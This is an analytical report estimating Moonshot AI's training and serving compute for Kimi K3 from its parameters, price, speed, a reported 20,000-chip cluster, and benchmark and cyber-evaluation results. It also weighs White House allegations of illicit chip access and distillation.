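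A developer can also rent chips in another country, as Moonshot allegedly did for Kimi K3. If a Chinese developer trains a model in a Malaysian data center, the chips never enter China, so they won't appear in Chinese import records or in an estimate of the country's total compute. The developer can return the chips when the run ends. A developer with 1,000 H100s of its own could rent 2,300 more for 90 days, use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and have only its original 1,000 chips again before it releases the model.

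## What could outsiders infer about Moonshot's compute from Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its parameters later that month. Until then, outsiders could see only its scores, price, speed and a few design figures. Once the parameters were public, they could check what they had inferred from these. Bloomberg also reported the size of the cluster that trained K3, so outsiders can compare a calculation of its training compute with the reported hardware.

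### Combining estimates

Errors in compute estimates are factors, so an analyst who has several estimates should average their logarithms and give more weight to the precise ones:

log₁₀ C = Σ wᵢ log₁₀ Cᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (log₁₀ fᵢ)²

Each Cᵢ is an estimate, and fᵢ is the factor that defines its 90% interval. The factor f for the combined estimate follows from log₁₀ f = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ).

Suppose one method gives 10²⁵ FLOP within 3x and another gives 3 × 10²⁵ within 10x. The weights are 4.4 and 1, and the combined estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within 2.7x. Adding the second estimate raises the first by about 20% and narrows its interval slightly.

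This works only if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the interval for the same average is 3.2x, which is wider than the first estimate's interval. Errors are correlated whenever two estimates share an assumption. For example, estimates from ten benchmarks will all be too high if the developer's algorithms are unusually good.

The formula also assumes the stated intervals are right. Two estimates of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, each within 1.5x, would combine to 3.2 × 10²⁵ within 1.3x, which is outside both intervals. In that case the analyst should find out which estimate is wrong instead of averaging them.

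### From K2.6 to K3

K3's predecessor, K2.6, came out three months earlier. The table assumes that K2.6 kept the size of the original K2, which has 32 billion active parameters.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 2.8x |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104 billion | 3.3x |
| Price per million output tokens | $4 | $15 | 3.8x |
| Tokens per second for one user | about 35 | 32.9 | 0.9x |
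| Artificial Analysis index | 44 | 57 | +13 points |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) is the source for K3's price and speed figures. It reports that Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and did not price K3 as a discount substitute for American models.

At launch, Moonshot disclosed the total parameter count and said that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but it did not give the number of active parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, multiplied the two figures:

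2.8 trillion × 16 / 896 = 50 billion

Moonshot's technical report gives the true number as 104 billion. The shortcut undercounts because every token also passes through parts of the model outside those 16 experts, such as the attention layers. A training compute estimate based on 50 billion active parameters would have been too low by a factor of two.

K3's price would have led to a better estimate, if the analyst had started from Moonshot's previous model. With the general assumptions used earlier (an overhead of 6 and a markup of 3), a price of $15 implies 298 billion active parameters, within 3.7x. The true value is inside that range, but the central estimate is almost three times too high. Scaling up from K2.6 instead gives

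32 billion × 15 / 4 = 120 billion

which is only 15% too high. Whatever overhead and markup K2.6 had, they cancel if K3 has the same ones. The close match is partly luck, because Moonshot could easily have chosen a different markup for a model near the frontier.

These two estimates also show how combining estimates can mislead when their errors are not independent. If the analyst thought the second estimate was accurate to within 2x and combined it with the first, the result would be 146 billion, further from the truth than 120 billion. Both estimates start from the same $15 price, so averaging them can't correct a misreading of it.

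Outsiders could have inferred almost nothing from K3's speed. Under the square-root rule for dense models, a fall from 35 to 32.9 tokens per second implies a model 1.13 times as large. Moonshot probably kept K3 near the slowest speed that users accept, as other developers seem to do.

### Training compute

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the earlier model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to make the model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), bringing the total to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

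For K3 the number of tokens is missing. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists the size of both its text and its image training data as undisclosed. There are two useful precedents. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, and K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter would give K3 about 50 trillion. A range of 30 to 60 trillion therefore seems reasonable:

6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

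6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 60 × 10¹² = 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham's estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is in the lower part of this range. K3 would have taken 6 to 13 times as much training compute as K2. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Her remark would have led outsiders to underestimate the size of Moonshot's next training run.

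The formula covers only pretraining, but Moonshot also used a lot of compute for post-training. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single model. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model could run programs.

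The number of sandboxes gives a rough estimate of the computation. If the model wrote 100,000 tokens in each sandbox, the total would be 5.1 trillion tokens. Generating them takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training on them takes another 6, which adds up to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than all of K2's pretraining, but only 11 to 23% of K3's estimated pretraining. At 10,000 tokens per sandbox, the share would be 1 to 2%. The share of chip time would be larger than the share of FLOP, because chips achieve lower utilization when they generate text.

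### Checking the estimate against a reported cluster

At 40% utilization, pretraining K3 would have taken 13 to 26 million H100-hours, which would cost $26 million to $53 million at $2 an hour. An outsider who assumed a 90-day run would infer a cluster of 6,100 to 12,200 H100-equivalents.

According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported a larger figure, saying that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips it got through Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several sources said the chips were H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as H100s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it would not say which chips were involved.

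If the chips were H200s, the reported cluster could have done the pretraining in 27 to 55 days. The report and the calculation are compatible, but the outsider's guess of 90 days was too long, so they would have estimated a cluster only 30 to 61% of the reported size.

The cluster also provides a second estimate of training compute. If the run took 60 days, within 2x, at 40% utilization, within 1.3x, then

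20,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

with an interval of 2.1x. The parameter count gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 42 trillion tokens, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. To be cautious, the analyst might allow a factor of 2 for the token count. The two estimates combine to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within 1.7x, or about 2.0 to 5.4 × 10²⁵.

It is fair to treat the two estimates as independent, since one depends on an unknown number of tokens and the other on an unknown number of days. But the second is only as reliable as Bloomberg's sources. It would be too high if Moonshot used part of the cluster for other work during the run, and too low if the chips were faster than H200s.

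### Serving fleet and total compute

For K3, with 30 to 60 trillion tokens, the previous section's formula for total compute gives about 31,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 12,000 to 79,000. If Moonshot had 20,000 H200s, the lower end rises to 20,000. The Alibaba cluster, which Bloomberg described as a substantial portion of Moonshot's capacity, would be about two-thirds of the central estimate.

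Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions. Mowshowitz reports that the company wanted to prioritize existing members while it added capacity. Users complained of failed requests, and some never got an answer.

The pause is good evidence that Moonshot had too few chips for serving, but it does not show that the fleet was small or had stopped growing. K3 needs 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token as K2.6. If every user had switched to K3 and sent the same amount of text, even twice as many serving chips would have been too few. K3 also tends to write long answers, and the launch attracted new users.

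Later reports suggest that the shortage lasted. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, for a significantly larger model. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that Moonshot was interested mainly in serving capacity in those data centers, though it also asked about training clusters.

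According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot rented 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, a Blackwell model, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang in an August deal (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The United States requires a license to sell these chips to China. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor.

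The owner had used its contract with Moonshot as security for a bank loan. A well-known customer strengthens a loan application, so the documents alone are not conclusive. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers.

Even if the documents are accurate, the deal adds little to Moonshot's total compute. At eight chips per server, it covers 256 B300s, or about 640 H100-equivalents, roughly 2% of the central estimate above. The servers would matter more for serving users. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight GB300s, which are from the same chip generation, so each B300 server could probably hold a complete copy of the model. By Epoch AI's measure of agent workloads, the 256 chips would have the serving capacity of about 3,400 H100s.

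The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated was about 350% above the American rate. An analyst who knew only the rent and applied American prices would have inferred about 1,150 chips instead of 256. Estimates based on a Chinese laboratory's spending can be much too high if the laboratory rents restricted chips at such prices.

### How far behind is K3?

Moonshot's report says that K3 still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It came very close to them on some tests, and ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents.

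Mowshowitz put the lag at at least four months, and his best guess was six. An unofficial, preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index placed K3 between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, also about six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean Ball, the OpenAI executive, found it about as good at programming as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind.

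If the algorithms are equally good, lags of four, six and eight months correspond to compute ratios of about 3x, 5x and 9x, using the average figures in *Rosetta Stone*. Greenblatt's figure is the most relevant to training compute, because Mowshowitz also thinks K3's post-training is closer to the frontier than its pretraining. Greenblatt based it on measurements of how well models do mathematics in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps, so it is separate evidence from the number of active parameters.

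The best independent tests of K3 cover only cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published them a week after launch in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a company network on which the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

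| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not stated in the text |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | not stated in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | not stated in the text | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, but far behind the best American models. An analyst who used only these results would infer a much larger gap in compute than one who used AA-Briefcase.

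Distillation could explain some of the difference between fields. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a laboratory that trained on their models' outputs would get few examples of hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those safeguards off. But K3 may also be weak at long chains of reasoning, or Moonshot may have left such tasks out of its training data. The size of the weakness is uncertain too, because Mowshowitz cites another private security test on which K3 performed similarly to GPT-5.5.

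### The White House allegations

Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips and of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence for the distillation claim.

The claim about chips has some support. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. Buying them would have broken American rules, while renting was generally legal at the time. The United States announced a rule against such remote access in November. Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal shows that Moonshot sought Blackwell capacity abroad, but not that it used any to train K3.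 The disputed B300 contract can't show that either, because it dates from the month after K3's launch.

Outsiders can't tell from K3 itself which chips trained it. Over 90 days, 6,100 to 12,200 H200s or about 2,400 to 4,900 GB300s could have supplied the same training compute, and the finished model would look the same. Its number format is a slight clue. From an early stage of post-training, Moonshot prepared K3 to run with 4-bit parameters, which Blackwell chips like the GB300 can process directly and Hopper chips like the H200 can't. However, developers can simulate 4-bit numbers on older chips during training, and the format saves memory on any hardware. The format mostly suggests that Moonshot expected someone, possibly including American cloud companies, to serve K3 on newer chips.

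Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. Earlier Claude models are more plausible sources, because, as the Moonshot employee pointed out, Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days before K3's launch.

### Could the jump alone have revealed new chips?

Comparing K3 with Moonshot's previous model cancels any error that affects both equally, such as a constant advantage in efficiency. Changes between the two models do not cancel:

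apparent compute ratio = true compute ratio × efficiency gain × change in s

Training K3 took 3.2 to 6.4 times as much compute as training K2.5. If K2.6 took about as much as K2.5 and efficiency rose 2.5-fold, the ratio of K3's training compute to K2.6's, estimated from benchmarks, would be 8 to 16. If s, the factor by which distillation raises a benchmark estimate, also rose from 1.5 to 3, the estimated ratio would be 16 to 32.

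K3's jump of 13 index points was not enough to reveal new chips, as another model from the same summer shows. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the next-best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June, a score of 51.1, which is 7 points above K2.6. If GLM-5.2 kept the 744 billion parameters of GLM-5, Z.ai achieved more than half of K3's gain over K2.6 with a model smaller than K2.6. An analyst who inferred a much larger training run from such a gain by Moonshot could easily have been wrong.

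The jump also looks more sudden than Moonshot's progress was. K2, K2.5 and K2.6 were versions of a one-trillion-parameter model, and K3 was the first new size in a year. It is therefore fairer to compare K3 with the original K2 of July 2025. The table converts each source of improvement into capability units, using the *Rosetta Stone* study's average gain from compute.

| Source of improvement since K2 | Factor | Expected gain in capability units |
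|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3x–12.6x | 0.31–0.43 |
| Claimed gain in efficiency | 2.5x | 0.15 |
| Both together | 16x–31x | 0.46–0.58 |

The same study found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. K3's preliminary index score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If K2 was also on that line, and the line rises about as fast as the frontier, then more compute and the claimed efficiency gain account for all or nearly all of K3's improvement over K2. Mowshowitz, who didn't do this calculation, similarly wrote that K3 may be about as good as one would expect from a Kimi model of its size.

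Moonshot's claim of a 2.5x efficiency gain is plausible. In its launch post, Moonshot attributes the gain to changes in architecture, training methods and data. One change, called Attention Residuals, lets each layer of the model draw directly on the results of much earlier layers, instead of only on a running total. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from a simplified version of it at 1.25x, so everything else would have to contribute 2x. A 2.5x gain in a year is also below the 3x to 10x that seems typical of the field, so it doesn't suggest that Moonshot exaggerated.

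A better algorithm alone could not have produced the improvement, though. At the average gain from compute, 0.55 units correspond to a 26-fold increase in effective compute, and Moonshot claims only a factor of 2.5 from better algorithms. More training compute could easily explain the rest, because K3's public parameter count implies that it took several times K2's training compute, unless Moonshot trained it on far fewer tokens than other developers use.

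This leaves little that only distillation could explain, but distillation may still have contributed. The gain from compute was lower for the newest Llama models than for the older ones, and at that lower value, compute and efficiency would account for only 0.33 to 0.41 units. Distillation could then have contributed as much as a sixfold increase in compute. Moonshot also ran its benchmarks at maximum reasoning effort, which raises scores without more training. It is therefore impossible to tell from the score whether distillation contributed nothing or a great deal, and the case for it has to rest on other evidence, such as records of requests to Claude.

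The larger training run is better evidence of new chips than the score. The formula for total compute gives about 3,500 H100-equivalents for K2, with a range of 1,500 to 8,300. The range for K3 starts at 12,000, above the top of K2's range, so Moonshot probably had far more computing power in 2026 than in 2025.

Moonshot could still have trained K3 without many new chips by giving it a larger share of its R&D compute. If K2 had used only 5% of that compute, and K3 had used 25% and been trained on 30 trillion tokens, Moonshot's total compute would have needed to grow by only about 26%. Outsiders have no figures for either share.

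Chips that are new to Moonshot may also have been in use elsewhere for years. If the Bloomberg report is right, Moonshot got its 20,000 chips from Alibaba, which could have bought them long before and used them for other customers. In that case Moonshot's compute grew severalfold without adding to China's total. The cluster's location is also unclear, because Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and sublet them to customers in China. An official who correctly inferred from K3 that Moonshot had more chips would therefore not know whether any had been moved across a border.
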